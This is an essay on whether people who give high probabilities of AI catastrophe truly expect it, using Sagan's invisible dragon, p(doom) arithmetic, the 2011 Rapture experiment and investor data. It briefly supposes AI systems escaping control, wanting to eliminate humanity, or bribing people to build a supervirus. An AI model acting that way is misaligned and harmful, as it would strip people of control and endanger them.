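# Belief in belief, and whether people who predict AI catastrophe act on what they say

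## The invisible dragon and the charge against people who predict AI catastrophe

In the sense used here, people have "belief in belief" when they think it is good or proper to believe something and think they do believe it, but expect events to unfold as if it were false. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized the term in his writing on religion. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and the dangers of AI, connected it to the astronomer Carl Sagan's story about an invisible dragon.

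Critics now use this idea, or a similar argument, against people who predict an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Yudkowsky is one of the best known of these people. Some of them give catastrophe high odds within a decade or two, yet pay into pensions, have children, or take jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. The critics infer that they don't really believe what they say. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "really believe" means, which is easiest to see in the dragon story.

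### The dragon in the garage

In *The Dragon in My Garage*, a chapter of his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan imagines seriously telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan explains that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests putting flour on the floor to catch her footprints, but Sagan says she floats. The visitor suggests using an infrared sensor to detect the fire, but Sagan says the fire gives off no heat. When the visitor suggests spray-painting the dragon to make her visible, Sagan says she has no body for the paint to stick to. He has a special reason why every other test the visitor proposes won't work either.

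Sagan's own point was about the claim. If no conceivable experiment could count against the dragon, it is hard to say how she differs from no dragon at all, and the visitor's failure to disprove her is no evidence that she exists. Sagan called such assertions "veridically worthless", however much they may excite our sense of wonder. He also considered a version in which footprints appear in the flour while the visitor watches, the sensor's reading goes off the scale, and the paint reveals a jagged crest bobbing in the air. Even a determined sceptic would then have to admit that something is there.

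Yudkowsky (2007), in *Belief in Belief*, used the story to make a different point, about the claimant's mind. When the visitor offers to listen for breathing, the claimant says at once that the dragon is inaudible. When the visitor offers to measure carbon dioxide, the claimant says the dragon doesn't breathe. To have the right excuse ready before anyone has run the test, the claimant must already know how the test will come out. Someone who expected a dragon would be eager to run the tests. The claimant therefore has an accurate picture of an ordinary garage, and that picture determines what the claimant expects to find on opening the door.

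The advance excuse is a useful sign that what someone professes to believe differs from what they anticipate, but it can mislead. Suppose a claimant spread flour last week, hoping to find prints, found none, and sadly concluded that the dragon must float. This person also predicts clean flour and has an excuse ready, yet may sincerely believe in a floating dragon. A ready excuse shows that someone expects the test to find nothing, but it is weaker evidence that they don't believe. It is better to ask the claimant whether there is any test, however odd, that they would expect the dragon to pass.

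### Dennett's idea and Yudkowsky's amendment

Dennett devoted a chapter of *Breaking the Spell* (2006), his book on religion as a natural phenomenon, to belief in belief. He began by observing that when something is hard to believe, people often find it much easier to believe that they *ought* to believe it. One of the chapter's epigraphs comes from someone who told the sociologist Alan Wolfe that God honours the wish to believe, whether or not the person is sure. Dennett also hypothesised that the attitude spreads because a religion that accepts the wish to believe, or even pretence, can take in people it would otherwise struggle to convert. He regretted how little research anyone had done on this.

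Dennett's use of "belief in belief" is broader than the definition above. It covers a devout person who believes in God and also thinks such belief is good, and an atheist who thinks it is good for other people. In a 2007 interview, excerpted in the blog post *Quote of the Day* (2008), Dennett described a faith reduced to this approval, with no implications beyond those of thinking it would be good to believe in God. He said such religion is so "laundered of content" that it may well be consistent with science. A rough test is to look at what a person does and ask whether someone who merely approved of the belief would act differently.

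It is possible to fail such a test, but that is little evidence of how many people do. One of Dennett's readers objected in the blog post *Daniel Dennett on Belief in Belief* (2009) that Dennett greatly overestimates how many people only believe in belief, given how fanatically many religious people hold their views. The same caution applies to any group, including AI researchers.

Yudkowsky thought Dennett's idea of belief in belief was central to explaining the person who claims to have a dragon, but that it made the psychology too simple. For one thing, people hardly ever notice that they merely believe in belief. They see believing as virtuous, so admitting "I only think I ought to believe this" would mean admitting that they lack the virtue. Most people won't admit that even to themselves, so they think they believe. Yudkowsky's example is a child who has begun to doubt Santa Claus but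 feels *supposed* to believe in him, and tries to deny the doubts.

His other amendment was that people can hold beliefs without putting them into words. When you open your bedroom door, you expect to find no dragon behind it, even though you never think the words "there is no dragon". Yudkowsky wanted "belief" to cover these unspoken expectations, which he called "anticipation-controllers", and "belief in belief" to cover the equally unspoken flinch away from giving up a claim. The claimant may dread ridicule, or may be attached to being the person who discovered the dragon. For Yudkowsky, belief in belief requires the claimant to have an accurate model that governs what they expect, and also to act mentally to protect either the free-floating statement that there is a dragon or their image of themselves as someone who believes in it.

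If that is right, the question "does the claimant really believe in the dragon?" has no single answer, because the statement and the expectation are different kinds of belief and one person can hold both. Some psychologists have also come to doubt that there is a single answer. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo ran three studies, with 1,843 American adults, on whether the word "belief" covers more than one kind of attitude. Yudkowsky offered no experiment. His argument relies on an imagined claimant and on the reader recognising the flinch, which is enough to make the condition plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

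Yudkowsky has a well-known rule that beliefs should "pay rent" in anticipated experience. You ask what each belief leads you to expect or, better, what it forbids, and you drop the belief if the answer is nothing. Suppose you drop a bowling ball from a 120-metre building just as a clock's second hand reaches twelve. If you believe that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second, you should expect the crash about five seconds later (the square root of 2 × 120 / 9.8), with the hand at one, so the belief passes the test. Two people who quarrel over whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it would expect the same playback from a recorder left beside the tree, so their disagreement fails it. The rule helps people who haven't noticed that one of their beliefs predicts nothing, but Yudkowsky says the dragon-claimant has a deeper problem. It is easy to connect a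 dragon in the garage with experience, since you would expect to open the door and see it. The claimant has already made this connection, and therefore knows which observations need excuses.

### Lying, weakness of will and make-believe

Other conditions produce the same mismatch between words and deeds, and people who accuse each other of insincerity tend to run them together.

Some critics of AI worry allege something close to lying, which is saying what you know you don't believe. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), describes worry about what to do if AI becomes intelligent as "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". A marketing ploy requires someone who knows that it is one. Accusing someone of belief in belief is different, and perhaps gentler, because it means accepting that they are sincere but wrong about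 their own mind. Liars can be caught by finding out what they tell their friends, but this doesn't work on people who believe in belief, because they tell their friends the same thing they tell everyone else.

Someone who fails to act through weakness of will still expects the outcome. Suppose one smoker fully expects cigarettes to shorten their life but lights another anyway. A second has always agreed that smoking kills, because sensible people agree to that, but has never expected it to kill *them*. They behave the same way, but when the doctor calls with bad news, the first is frightened and the second is both frightened and astonished. Conduct can therefore show that something is wrong between a person's words and actions, but you need to know what surprises them to tell whether they lack the expectation or have merely failed to act on it.

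In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) describes a further possibility, that people may enjoy these stories without believing them. He suggests that some viewers of television programmes about ancient aliens become so absorbed in make-believe that they might even say they believe it. Tales of apocalypse may work in the same way. Levy distinguishes believers from enthusiasts by whether good evidence persuades them and whether they act on what they say beyond posting online. His main example is a May 2012 Ipsos poll in which one person in seven around the world reported believing that the end was near, and 8% named December 2012, when the Mayan calendar resets. Few of them, he remarks, seem to have lost sleep, made sure to visit their loved ones, or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. This is only his impression, since he cites no figures on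 loans, but it is a reasonable one.

Levy then applies the same two checks to climate scientists who predict catastrophe, and thinks they pass. They hold their evidence to an unusually high standard, they are visibly anxious, and some decide against having children. He is more hesitant about AI. He says some people who embrace talk of doom probably enjoy it without believing it, but it is probably too soon to judge whether the experts believe it.

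### p(doom) and the professor at the festival

Those experts usually offer a number called p(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. The term caught on outside the field in 2023. The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat just not the way you think* describes executives and safety researchers exchanging these estimates that year, with worry peaking in May. That month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

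Estimates of p(doom) vary widely. A paper discussed in the newsletter Faster, Please! lists Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, at 0%, Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. The meaning of "doom" varies too. In The Conversation it is a large-scale catastrophe. A columnist in The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* takes it to mean a superintelligence killing every human in the coming decades. In the paper it means an existential catastrophe this century, though the paper's own version narrows this to extinction once superintelligent AI has arrived. Hinton, listed there at about 50%, gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within the next 20 years in an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). He may have changed his mind or been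 answering a different question. Judging whether someone's pension saving is consistent with their p(doom) therefore requires knowing which catastrophe they meant, and by when.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, heard a panel discussion on AI at a festival. One of the speakers, a professor of computer science, told the audience that there was a 99% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct in ten years or so. He was enthusiastic and very funny, and the room laughed as he explained how an AI might use bitcoin to bribe people online into making a supervirus. Afterwards, Bloom asked him how all this affected his own life, and whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor ducked the questions. Bloom conceded that it was none of his business, but guessed that the professor did so partly because he could see where the questions led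 and did not want to admit that his views had "no effect at all on how he lived his life".

It's a good story but weak evidence. It concerns one man, who didn't answer, so readers don't learn whether he had a college fund. People dodge a stranger's questions about money for many reasons. He might have had a pension and a sound argument for keeping it that was too long to give at a festival. He might equally have emptied his pension and preferred not to say so. Bloom presents his reading as a bet, and it should be treated as one. The bet is also only about the professor's conduct. Bloom doesn't write that the man disbelieved his own 99%, though most readers will infer that he did.

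Others make the charge themselves, or come close. The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have repeatedly challenged people who predict doom to back their predictions with money. Caplan argues that anyone who expects the world to end should be glad to borrow now and repay later. Heads of AI labs face a version of the charge about their work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% while his company builds the systems in question. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* remarks that most people might start walking more if told that their car had a one-in-four chance of exploding at each turn of the key, whereas Amodei would apparently become a mechanic.

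Critics sometimes also treat unwillingness to bet as a reason to dismiss the prediction itself, but that conclusion needs a separate argument. If the festival professor turned out to have only belief in belief, the audience would have good reason to stop counting his 99% as expert testimony, but they would have learned nothing directly about AI.

### The two steps of the charge

Without the anecdotes, the charge comes to this:

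1. The person's conduct does not fit the belief they profess.
2. Therefore the belief is not real: the person does not anticipate what they say they anticipate.

Critics have to rely on conduct because they can't check a prediction about 2036 today, as a visitor can check Sagan's garage. "Extinction within about ten years" still has content that the claim about the dragon lacks, because it rules out many things, including the professor's retirement in 15 years. A p(doom) with no date, from someone who explains in advance why nothing will look unusual until the very end, is much closer to the dragon. With either sort of prediction, a critic who wants to know today what the speaker expects must look for other evidence, and pension contributions are an obvious place to look.

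The first step fails if the belief doesn't imply that the person should act differently. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% also puts the chance of needing a pension at 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that people have lived under the threat of nuclear annihilation for decades, and argues that a small but real risk of that kind generally shouldn't radically change what they do. The step also fails if the critic has the facts wrong. Tangermann reports in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement* that some researchers have stopped saving, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI.

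A worried researcher who is asked about their pension will often have a reason ready. It only superficially resembles the claimant's reply that the dragon is inaudible, though someone who has just learned to watch for advance excuses could confuse the two. The claimant is explaining away the absence of results that a real dragon would plainly have produced. The researcher is disputing whether a real belief in catastrophe would have led to an empty pension account. Before calling that an evasion, somebody has to calculate whether saving would make sense for a person with the researcher's beliefs.

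The second step, from the mismatch to belief in belief, can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a calculation shows that a person with this belief and these wishes would have stopped saving years ago, but the person still saves. They may not expect catastrophe, as the critic says. Or they may expect it and still save because they are weak-willed like the first smoker, because saving is a habit, or because they don't want to explain an empty pension account to their spouse. The critic has to show that belief in belief explains the saving better than these alternatives do. The mismatch alone can't show that, because each alternative would also produce it.

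## Working out what a stated probability of catastrophe predicts about conduct

If the festival professor does have a pension, a critic can fairly easily work out whether it is consistent with his 99% estimate. Most people who give a p(doom) offer lower and vaguer numbers, so the critic must settle what they claimed, convert it into a yearly risk, and account for what they want and think would help before judging how much their behaviour reveals about their beliefs.

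### What the number refers to

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His estimate is unusually easy to use for predicting conduct because he specified an outcome (everybody dies) and a deadline, and didn't make it conditional on something else, such as someone first building a superintelligence.

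The podcast host Liron Shapira puts the probability of doom by 2050 at 50%. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a 2026 interview, he defines doom as humanity permanently losing more than 99% of the value it could have had, which doesn't necessarily mean that everybody dies. He then offers a definition he thinks might be cleaner, that the future will hold less value than the present. The two definitions are very different. Shapira says that a naive extrapolation gives the future a quadrillion times as much value as the present. Humanity could lose 99% of that and still have ten trillion times what it has now.

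In *My AI Opinions*, also from 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander gives 20% as the chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as AIs that serve an abhorrent regime. Thirty per cent of the remaining 80% is 24%, so his number would be 44% if he counted every permanent loss as doom.

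The conduct a critic should expect from someone depends on which of these figures the critic uses. Someone who expects to live under a dictatorship might still need a pension, unlike someone who expects to die. Alexander even thinks things would probably go fine in most cases where someone used AI to seize power. A figure near 20% is therefore a better starting point than 44% for judging whether he should be saving.

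Surveys have the same problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question that 1,321 AI researchers answered in 2023, about the chance of AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Yet in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny, but it shows that two people with identical expectations could report different numbers because they define doom differently.

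Alexander's 20% estimate also has no date attached. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before it is too late. Simple multiplication would bring his p(doom) down to 12%. He leaves it at about 20%, partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, perhaps by centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". Delay does matter for retirement planning, because a catastrophe in 2200 gives someone who is 45 today no reason to stop saving.

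Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). To get a forecast from a claim like this, you also need the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by a given date. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if AI comes to outperform people at everything, and gives even odds of that happening within 20 years. Their chance of catastrophe within 20 years is about 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and less if they expect a delay before the catastrophe. A critic who treats the 40% as their forecast doubles the risk they predicted. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* expects listeners to make this mistake if people start quoting the risk from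 superintelligence built with present techniques.

People also choose these numbers partly for their effect on others. Shapira says he uses 50% to express how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%, and that he is flexible by tens of percentage points. Alexander admits he may be attached to 20% because it sounds neither too high nor too low. Both are open about this, so it isn't dishonest, but the professed number may differ somewhat from what the person anticipates. It is safer to do the next calculation for a range of values and see whether the answer changes.

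### From a total to an annual risk

Annual risk is the chance of catastrophe in one year, given that none has happened before. If someone gives a 50% chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk h satisfies (1 − h)^20 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/20), or about 3.4%. Dividing 50% by 20 gives 2.5% a year, which is too low, because the chance of getting through 20 years at that risk is 0.975^20, or about 60%, which leaves only a 40% chance of catastrophe. Treating the risk as continuous gives a rate of ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5% a year, which is close enough to 3.4% that either figure can be used to judge whether someone's pension decisions fit their forecast.

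The same formula converts Hubinger's 10% in a decade to just over 1% a year, and the festival professor's 99% in a decade to about 37% a year. A critic who expects the same behaviour from both men ignores a roughly 35-fold difference in annual risk. For comparison, Shapira puts the annual chance that nuclear war sends humanity back to the Stone Age at 1%.

A constant rate is the simplest assumption, but it often isn't what people have in mind. Some think most of the danger lies in the next few years, and if humanity gets through them it will probably be all right. Suppose the person who gives 50% within 20 years puts 40 of the 50 percentage points in the first five. Their annual risk is then 9.7% for five years and 1.2% for the next fifteen. The table shows how this changes the survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by a given date.

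| Years from now | Survival probability, constant risk | Survival probability, front-loaded risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% |
| 5 | 84% | 60% |
| 10 | 71% | 56% |
| 15 | 59% | 53% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |

If you are saving money that you won't touch for 20 years, the two timelines give you the same odds of living to spend it. They give different odds of living to benefit from something sooner, such as a long training course. After five years without a catastrophe, the front-loaded timeline gives an 83% chance of reaching year 20, and the constant one gives 59%. Someone who holds the front-loaded timeline might sensibly start saving more at that point. An outsider could mistake this for a loss of belief, but it follows from the original timeline.

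Shapira puts most of the risk in the early years. He gives 10% in the next year or two, 40% by the early 2030s and 50% by 2050. If "the next year or two" means by 2028 and "the early 2030s" means 2032, his annual risk is about 5% at first, then nearly 10%, and only about 1% after 2032. He holds these numbers loosely, so only the overall pattern deserves much trust. Alexander's timeline has roughly the opposite pattern. In the scenario he finds most likely, AI able to do 90% of knowledge work arrives in 2031, and humans lose the ability to stop it only in the late 2030s or early 2040s. Spreading his 20% evenly over the years would therefore overstate the risk he sees in 2028.

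### What else a prediction needs

Even with an exact annual risk, you can't predict what a person will do without also knowing what they want, what they think would help, and what they think is permitted.

Two people who both put the annual risk at 3.4% can reasonably act differently if they want different things. Someone who mainly wants to see Patagonia before she dies should probably book the flight, while someone who mainly wants not to be poor at eighty has a decent case for carrying on as before, since they may well live to need the money. Shapira reasons in both ways. He thinks people in his position should bring forward whatever they most want to do before they die, and he is more comfortable spending early, but he says it is "not a huge shift" because he may still have to retire.

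Critics who leave out these premises can make bad predictions. The clearest case is the argument that anyone who sincerely expected AI to kill everyone would turn to violence. *You can't trust violence*, a 2026 post that denounces such violence, quotes the argument's usual form: "If you really thought AI could kill everyone, you'd be bombing AI companies". In September 2026, the blogger Sean Goedecke also described how some people felt that AI researchers couldn't possibly believe what they were saying, because if they did they would be attacking data centres instead of posting on Twitter.

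Someone who believes catastrophe is coming can be expected to turn to violence only if they also think an attack would make extinction less likely and would be permissible. Prominent believers reject both premises.

Yudkowsky argued against the first in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in April 2026. In his view, superintelligence would be just as deadly if built in another country, so only a ban that works everywhere can help. Removing one executive, researcher or company would change almost nothing, because others would buy the same chips and find the same results a few months later. He writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. He also expects violence to lose the movement the sympathy of the public and politicians, whom it needs to get a treaty.

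More certainty about the danger doesn't change this. Yudkowsky asks how sure you would have to be that your child had terminal cancer before you started killing puppies. It doesn't matter how sure you are, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that the comparison is too easy, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company has some influence on AI, and an attacker may hope to gain time. The analogy does have this flaw, but Yudkowsky's argument about replacement and delay already addresses the hope of gaining time.

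Other commenters doubted that nonviolence works better. One commenter cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Reading about nonviolent protests increased support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reading about violent ones had no clear effect. Another replied that such experiments can't measure what violent groups achieve through intimidation, and that few academics would want to publish the opposite result. *You can't trust violence* adds that the best-known historical research is about movements for independence or regime change, which may not resemble a campaign about AI.

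The evidence is therefore incomplete, but the critic's argument doesn't depend on it. The critic is predicting what believers would do, so the question is whether they think violence would help. Yudkowsky could sincerely expect extinction even if he is wrong about that.

Someone who thinks an attack is more likely to wreck a treaty than to delay a superintelligence has an enormous reason not to carry it out, because the stakes are equally large if it backfires. This answers a critic who might say that when everyone's life is at stake, even a small chance of success is worth taking.

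The second premise can fail by itself. A person may think that murder is wrong whatever it would achieve, and most people do think something like this. *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells readers who have calculated that violence would help to give up calculating consequences and stick to moral rules. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay were still uneasy that he spent so long on whether violence works. One recalled people asking him whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. Yudkowsky denied having said it would be, and linked to an older essay of his arguing that, among humans, the ends don't justify the means.

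Given the premises these believers actually hold, we should instead expect them to campaign for an international ban and want states to enforce it. Yudkowsky does both. He wants the great powers to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails. Even if this is a terrible policy, someone who regarded superintelligence as a minor worry would hardly support it.

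### How much an act reveals

Suppose a critic has supplied the missing premises and concludes that someone who acted on the belief would probably save less for retirement. The critic then learns that a person who professes the belief saves as much as anyone else. How much should this lower the critic's confidence that the person's belief is sincere?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people have a belief in catastrophe that guides their conduct, and another 100 profess the same belief but aren't guided by it. In the first group, 60 cut their saving. In the second, 40 do, for reasons unrelated to AI. The critic meets one of these 200 people, starts with a 50% credence that the belief is sincere, and finds that the person saves normally. Of the 100 normal savers, 40 are in the first group, so the critic's credence should fall from 50% to 40%. In this example, saving normally is only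 weak evidence that the belief is insincere.

What drives this result is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the observation if the belief guides the person, divided by its probability if it doesn't. Here it is 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. Multiplying the critic's original odds of 1:1 by two-thirds gives 2:3, which is 40% again. A ratio of one would mean that the observation tells the critic nothing. (The example counts a weak-willed believer as insincere, so even a strong result wouldn't prove belief in belief.)

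Many people save little whatever they think about AI, so forty per cent may not be too high a figure for those cutting their saving for no special reason. *You can't really bet on doom* argues that spending freely before an expected catastrophe is a poor signal of belief, because some people care much more about the present than the future or are bad at saving anyway.

The ratio also depends on the annual risk. At Hubinger's 1% a year, someone guided by the belief might barely change their saving, so the two groups would look nearly the same and the critic would learn almost nothing from a pension. The test is much sharper at the professor's 37% a year, so Paul Bloom picked a good person to ask, though he didn't get an answer. Suppose 95 out of 100 people guided by the 37% figure would stop saving for retirement, against the same 40 out of 100 of the others. Then 5 people from the first group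 and 60 from the second would save normally, so learning that the professor did would lower the critic's probability that he is guided by his stated belief from 50% to about 8%.

Critics sometimes cite several examples instead, such as the man's pension, college fund and new roof. These aren't independent evidence, because cautious, orderly people tend to have all three whatever they expect from AI. Once you know about the pension, the roof adds little. Three independent examples, each with a ratio of two-thirds, would bring a 50% credence down to 23%, so these three should lower it by less.

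Some acts are strong evidence that a belief guides someone, even though not doing them is only weak evidence against it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of people guided by the belief would give up a well-paid job over it, and only one in a thousand of the others would. If you start out 50% confident that the belief guides someone, seeing them resign should raise your confidence to 99%, while seeing them stay should lower it only to 47%, because most people guided by the belief stay too. Critics mostly cite what worried people have not done, which is the weaker kind of evidence for drastic acts like this. When someone does take such a step, it deserves more attention. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn about extinction, weeks before a stock-market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion.

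The most informative tests look at conduct that is private, requires sacrifice, can be dated, and differs between believers and non-believers. Privacy matters because people do some things to show others what they are like. This can lead to violence. Around the time of Yudkowsky's essay, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. According to the criminal complaint, as quoted by a commenter on the essay, the accused man wanted to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". He seems to have accepted the critics' idea that people prove their beliefs through violence.

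Sacrifice matters as evidence of belief because even private talk requires none. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear privately. If he is right, they probably aren't lying, but an executive gives up nothing by sounding frightened over lunch. The sacrifice should also be one that a non-believer would mind making, which rules out an expensive holiday for someone who wanted the holiday anyway.

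The test needs a date because someone who expects catastrophe "eventually" can nearly always explain why they haven't acted yet. And if believers and non-believers would mostly do the same thing, the likelihood ratio stays close to one however private, costly or well timed the test is. A pension decision is fairly private and involves real money, but for most stated probabilities it is poorly timed and does little to distinguish believers from non-believers. Economists came much closer to meeting all four conditions in 2011, when they let followers of Family Radio, a Christian broadcaster that had announced the Rapture for 21 May, choose between a little money before that day and more money after it.

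## How closely stated beliefs and conduct match in other cases

Harold Camping, the president of Family Radio, told his listeners that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until God destroyed it on 21 October. His network spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. Money payable after 21 May was worthless to anyone who believed him, and the economists Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) used this in *The Economics of Faith* to measure that belief in monetary terms.

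### Five dollars before the Rapture

On two Sundays in May 2011, the economists set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California. On the Saturday between, they did the same outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco for comparison. Adventists also expect Judgment Day, but their church holds that nobody can know the date.

Each participant got an answer sheet showing 50 balls, marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The experimenters then tossed coins to decide whether the participant's choices would count, which had a 6% chance for some people and a 50% chance for others. They drew a ball if the choices counted. A participant who had circled the amount on that ball got a cheque for it that could not be cashed for four weeks, and anyone else got a $5 cheque dated that day. Participants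 had good reason to answer honestly, because the circles affected only which of the two payments they would get for each ball, and a false answer could only get them the one they liked less.

The 29 Adventists wanted about $20 on average to wait four weeks for payment, and their median of $7 is in line with laboratory studies. The median follower of Camping wanted $500, the highest amount on the sheet. Only one of the 23 followers would wait for less, and that person wanted $200. If the followers had merely professed to believe Camping, they would have answered much as the Adventists did, because they could have told their friends that the world was ending and quietly taken the money in June.

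Turning $500 into a probability requires assuming that a typical follower was as impatient as the median Adventist, to whom $7 in four weeks was worth $5 now. To a follower who was sure of living an ordinary life in June, $500 then would have been worth 500 × 5/7, or about $357, now. Someone who values it at only $5 must think there is about a 5 in 357 chance, or 1.4%, of being able to use it, which implies a 98.6% belief in the Rapture. This is a minimum, because the sheet stopped at $500 and most followers might have turned down far more. Their choices matched what they said in the questionnaire, where nearly all of them said they were certain.

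Participants chose privately. The experimenters collected no identifying information, tried to stop participants from conferring, and paid everyone in the same way at a separate table. They excluded a mother and daughter from the results because the mother went over to discuss the experiment. A follower who circled $50 could have kept it from the congregation, so the results are hard to explain as signalling, meaning acting to show others what you believe.

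Privacy is less useful for ruling out belief in belief, because people who need to see themselves as believers still need to when nobody is looking. They might turn down June money to protect that self-image if refusing cost them little, as it did for some participants. Someone willing to wait for any amount of $5 or more would have won $79 on average if the choice counted. Insisting on $5 now therefore cost about $37 on average for people with a 50% chance of the choice counting, but less than $5 for those with a 6% chance. If followers had been turning down the money to protect their self-image, we might expect some to accept it when refusing cost eight times as much. The experimenters found no significant difference between the two groups, but with only 23 people they could easily have missed one. They also wondered whether believers would have turned down $5,000 or $5 million, but research-ethics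 rules kept them from offering such large sums.

Followers' actions outside the experiment make belief in belief less likely. News reports described some of them emptying bank accounts or closing businesses, and several participants told the experimenters they were making similar decisions. In the days before 21 May, members of an online forum about the prophecy said goodbye to one another. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the theory hadn't accounted for daylight saving time. These excuses are as bad as those of the man with the invisible dragon, but he had his ready before anyone ran a test, while the forum members seem to have come up with theirs because they were surprised.

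Augenblick and his co-authors think that people like these choose their beliefs. In their model, someone who suspects that only complete believers are saved may adopt complete belief, even if the evidence alone would have left them doubtful, and then handles their money accordingly. The experiment didn't test this account. If it is right, people can adopt a belief because they want to hold it and still fully expect what it predicts. Evidence that a safety researcher gains status or excitement from predicting catastrophe therefore wouldn't show that the researcher doesn't expect it.

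The sample was small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Some from both churches said the experiment was too much like gambling or working on the Sabbath. The economists infer that the strictest believers were the most likely to decline. If so, the result understates the group's faith. But some people may have declined because they had doubts they didn't want to face, which would make the result overstate the group's faith.

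A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that hardly anybody who gives a p(doom) is nearly certain of catastrophe within the month. The festival professor's 99% chance of extinction in ten years implies a 3.5% chance in any four weeks, if the risk is constant. If he had filled in the sheet and was otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, he should have wanted $7.25 to wait instead of $7. Evan Hubinger, with 10% in a decade, should have wanted about half a cent extra. The Adventists gave Judgment Day a 40% chance, on average, of arriving within their lifetimes, and they chose like people who expected nothing unusual. A 40% chance spread over several decades gives almost no reason to refuse a cheque dated next month, so their choices are no reason to doubt their sincerity.

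### Investors who act on a fraction of what they expect

Investing is a better guide to how people act on beliefs that fall well short of certainty. A standard economic model, published by Robert Merton in 1969, predicts what share of their savings people should put into stocks:

share in stocks = (expected return − safe return) / (γ × variance of returns)

Here γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value to a person. Stock returns have historically had a standard deviation of about 20% a year, which makes the variance 0.04. If someone with a γ of 4 expects stocks to return one percentage point more, the share they hold in stocks should rise by 0.01 / (4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points. With a γ of 6, it should rise by about 4.2 points.

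*Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2019) compared 46,419 survey answers from clients of Vanguard, a large American asset manager, with what those clients actually owned. The answers were collected from February 2017 to June 2020. Respondents held more than half a million dollars at the firm on average, so they had good reason to care. Yet each extra percentage point of expected return went with only 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. Merton's formula gives a response that small only if γ, which measures risk aversion, is about 36, while experiments usually find values between 3 and 10.

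The investors had little reason to lie to a survey about the stock market, and they wouldn't have impressed anyone by expecting a return of 8% instead of 6%. But they moved between a ninth and a sixth as much money as the formula predicts, so a critic who trusted the formula would have to call them insincere.

Part of the gap comes from measurement error in the survey. It asked people for their expected return both directly and by having them assign probabilities to a range of returns, and the two answers were only moderately correlated (0.49). Correcting for this noise, Giglio and colleagues raised their estimate from 0.7 to 1.18. Much of the rest seems to come from ordinary obstacles to acting on an opinion, such as taxes and not looking at the account. An investor who trades often, pays attention to the portfolio, feels confident and holds a tax-advantaged account responds about three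 times as strongly as the average one, which is close to what the formula predicts.

People also seldom act at the moment they change their minds. Changes in an investor's expectations did little or nothing to predict when the investor would trade, but when they did trade, the changes helped explain whether they bought or sold and how much. Similarly, a researcher whose p(doom) doubles in March might not make any changes to their pension until they change jobs two years later, and a critic who checked before then would see no effect on their saving.

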